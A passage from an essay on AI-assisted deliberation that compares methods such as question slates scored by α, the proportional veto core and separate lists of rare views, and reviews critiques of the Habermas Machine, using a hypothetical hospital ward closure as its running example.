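A view that falls short of the threshold can still be included. Under the simplest version of the rule, one statement for closure could satisfy all seventy supporters and one against could satisfy the twenty opponents, leaving three places in a slate of five. The slate would meet the guarantee whether the organisers used those places for the delay, the cold store and the reasons behind the opposition, or for three more sentences about cost.

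### Auditing the questions that reach the experts

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) tested how well real slates meet this standard. It used records from 12 sessions of deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of people discuss an issue in small groups and then question a panel of experts. The sessions covered American electoral reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. Between 48 and 293 people proposed questions in each session, but the panel had time for only 7 to 11 questions.

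The researchers assumed that people are satisfied with a slate to the extent that one of its questions resembles their own. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity of the embeddings. They then looked for groups that the slate had ignored. A group counts as ignored if some other participant's question is closer to every member's own question than anything on the slate is to any member's. The score compares the largest such group with the size that earns a place:

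α = (number of people in the largest ignored group) / (n/k)

A score above 1 means the slate left out a group large enough to claim a place on it. In one session on chatbots, 293 people proposed questions and the panel heard 11, so a group of about 27 people was large enough to claim one question. The moderators' selection scored 2.23, so it left out a group of about 60. The best possible selection from the participants' own questions scored 0.26 and left out no group larger than 7.

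The table averages the published scores over the 12 sessions.

| Who chose or wrote the questions | Average α (lower is better) | Sessions with a score above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.25 | 12 |
| Human moderators | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 attempts | 0.82 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 0.44 | 0 |
| Program that picks participants' own questions | 0.37 | 0 |

De and colleagues conclude that the model's slates consistently outperform the existing human process. That is slightly too strong, because GPT-4o's average attempt was worse than the moderators' choice in two of the 12 sessions. The comparison also favours the methods in the last two rows. The moderators did not know about the score, but the researchers used it to pick GPT-4o's best attempt, and the program searches directly for the slate with the lowest α.

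Picking from participants' own questions worked at least as well as writing new ones. The program that picked them beat GPT-4o's best attempt in six sessions, including all four with more than 150 people, and lost in three. Participants can also recognise their own questions on the slate, which may help them trust it. GPT-4o is now old, and a current model might write better questions.

No participant rated any of these slates, so the scores rely on the assumption that a question satisfies a person if its embedding is similar to that of their own question. The researchers checked this indirectly. The embedding models ranked a pair of questions with the same meaning as more similar than a pair with different meanings about 87% of the time. Slates the program chose using one embedding model also kept scores below 1 with two others. These checks suggest the measure can recognise a shared topic,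 but a person who asks why a reform would fail may not be satisfied by a question about why it would succeed.

A slate can also score better while leaving out an unusual question. In the first session on electoral reform, the moderators chose a question about whether the three members elected from each district would vote as a block or cast a third of a vote each. GPT-4o's best slate scored 0.42 against the moderators' 0.84 (lower is better), but it has no such question. It deals more generally with how proportional representation would affect parties and polarisation. The person who asked the question about districts may have noticed a practical problem that nobody else had seen, but losing one person's question would hardly change α.

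Organisers can still ask for more than the minimum by choosing the slate with the lowest α. For the hospital, the first spare place would then go to the request for a delay, since the nine would be the largest ignored group. The cold store would eventually get a place too, if one statement satisfied all seventy supporters of closure. In a real consultation, the seventy would have different reasons and conditions, and statements for their subgroups would probably fill the slate before a group of one got a place.

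### Protecting a minority inside one text

A group that needs a single text can protect minorities by giving them a veto instead of a statement of their own. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose doing this with the "proportional veto core", which Moulin introduced in 1981. Larger coalitions have more power to block a text. For example, a text cannot win if 30% of the participants all prefer the same 70% of the possible statements to it.

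Suppose a model writes 101 drafts about the hospital ward. The hundred respondents take turns to strike out the remaining draft they like least, and the one left at the end wins. The twenty opponents can together remove their twenty worst drafts, the nine can remove nine, and the pharmacist can remove one. The general condition for blocking a text is

share of statements that every member prefers to the text > 1 − coalition's share of the group + ε

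where ε is a tolerance that the organisers choose. With ε at zero, the nine can block a text if they all prefer more than 91% of the possible statements to it. A text's "critical ε" is the smallest tolerance at which nobody can block it, so a low value means that it has a good claim to be common ground.

The Habermas Machine offers no such guarantee. Chooi and colleagues point out that its Schulze method can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Its finding about minority influence also holds only on average. The minority's average weight after critiques was 0.36, but the average would also be 0.36 if the minority had a weight of 0.54 in two thirds of the groups and none in the rest.

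In their own, more extreme example, a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. The voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method then selects the insult, because it beats every neutral summary in a direct comparison. Under the proportional veto core, even 2% of the voters could block it. A group that size must prefer more than 98% of the statements to the insult, and these voters would prefer 99%.

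The researchers also calculated how many drafts and judgements a procedure needs when there are too many possible statements to list. The number grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance requires about four times as many. In simulations, their sampling method reliably found statements with a low critical ε, while the Schulze method and simple plurality voting sometimes chose statements with a high one. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground also did well, but much less so when the model was a poor match for the population. ChatGPT generated both the statements and the imaginary voters' preferences, so the results do not show how the methods would perform with real groups.

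The guarantee also depends on who writes the drafts. If 95 of the 101 drafts favour closure, the twenty opponents can remove the harshest ones but are still likely to end up with closure. Chooi and colleagues accept that participants must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other things, having the model write each draft from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen participant.

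The greater problem for the pharmacist is that a veto can only remove a text. Nearly all the drafts would omit the cold store, and the pharmacist could veto only one. The nine have a similar problem if they want the text to mention a delay, but they can at least block the drafts that call for immediate closure.

### Objections to seeking consensus

Some critics doubt that a machine should look for agreement at all, even with better voting rules. The philosopher Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but sees problems in a generator of consensus. He questions what kind of agreement it produces, whether it includes everyone morally, what idea of rationality it contains, and how it affects people's practical autonomy. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, he argues that Habermas himself treats some consensus as a precondition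 of the right kind of discussion, not as the goal around which to organise deliberation.

According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas made a similar complaint in an article in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. He argued that the researchers misunderstood his theory and said they appeared to be using his name for promotion.

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine puts too much weight on agreement and reduces participants to writing and rating opinions in private. Participants also have no say in the question. For the experiments, a model used a few examples to generate questions, and the designers removed any that were likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. In the hospital case, asking "Should the ward close?" makes people less likely to ask what else the ward is used for.

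Lazar and Manuali start from the view that democracy should, among other things, treat people as equals, help opponents live with the outcome and draw on what everyone knows. They argue that a summary that misses "one or two brilliant ideas" wastes knowledge, and that one that ignores a few people's warning of serious harm fails to treat those people as equals. They cite research suggesting that models are better at picking out frequent points with little information than rare, highly informative ones.

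Lazar and Manuali object that machine-written consensus gives the losing side less reason to accept the result. People who lose a majority vote can see how the votes produced the outcome, but they cannot inspect or repeat a language model's steps, or be sure that nobody manipulated the process. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that the goodwill in these experiments would survive a real conflict, because the participants mostly discussed matters that did not directly affect them. Patients who might lose their ward would probably be more suspicious of a consensus statement.

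According to MINT Lab's summary of their letter, Cohen and Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design choices. If so, high approval ratings are weaker evidence that a statement represents the group. Another criticism, published in Communications of the ACM, is that the study measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

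Tessler and colleagues have answers to several of these points. They count a statement such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as common ground, and it could set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. They intend the machine's texts as proposals that people can criticise or reject, not as binding decisions. Organisers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, and participants could see and correct the machine's predictions of their preferences. Their main worry about trust, the opposite of Cohen and Kugelberg's, is that people will reject good results because an algorithm produced them. They recommend explaining clearly how the system works.

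These replies only partly meet the objections. Anyone can inspect the voting rule, and participants rank the final candidates themselves, so the procedure is less opaque than a single model call. But the model still writes the candidates, and its predictions eliminate most of them before anyone votes. A statement that records disagreement would answer much of the case against consensus, but the published experiments tested statements of shared opinion, so they do not show how well the machine would describe a dispute.

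### A separate list of rare views and facts

A slate, a veto and a statement of disagreement all protect a group according to its size. This is reasonable for opinions, since a board should not give nine people's preference the same weight as seventy people's. But the cold store matters because of what will happen to the medicines, however many people mention it, and no choice of k or ε accounts for that.

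The simplest remedy is to attach a separate list to the main text. For the hospital, it could read:

> Nine of the 100 respondents asked the hospital to delay the decision. One respondent, a pharmacist, reported that the ward has the only cold store for certain medicines and that nobody has planned where those medicines will go. The hospital has not yet checked this.

The list adds 44 words to the 29-word summary and includes the two contributions the summary left out, which it treats differently. A minority view needs the number of people who hold it and any reason they gave, while a factual claim needs a source and a note on whether anyone has checked it, because the list would also include mistaken claims.

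In a large consultation, the list would need sorting. If one in a hundred of Canada's 64,600 responses contained a fact found nowhere else, the list would have 646 entries, and many would be no more useful than the comment about kombucha. Officials could start with the claims that would change the decision if true. A model could suggest an order, but it is doubtful that models can judge importance well, so people who know the subject should review that order and the full list should remain available.

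*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes building similar protection into the main text. Each draft would have to include at least one minority criticism and a "tension" line that names an unresolved conflict of values. The system would also calculate an erasure score, which penalises a draft for leaving out criticisms that somebody has marked as important:

erasure = sum, over the marked criticisms, of importance × (1 − highest similarity to any clause in the draft)

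The paper offers this as a blueprint and does not test it. It usefully counts importance separately from popularity, so a single comment can affect the result. But someone has to mark the comment as important first, and a similar sentence in the draft can make an omission look smaller than it is. In the earlier three-number embeddings, the cold store comment had a similarity of 0.6 to a sentence about closing the ward carefully. With an importance of 1, a draft containing that sentence would lose only 0.4 points, instead of 1, for leaving out the cold store.

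The same blueprint lets participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and gives people from small groups more challenges per round. It also suggests removing a comment, generating the text again and seeing what changes. If the hospital's summary stayed the same without the pharmacist's reply, the reply probably didn't influence it. Repeating this for every comment in a large consultation would take a lot of computation, and a model's wording can vary between attempts even when the comments are the same. For a short list of rare facts, it would take less work to send each entry to the person who supplied it and ask whether it is right.
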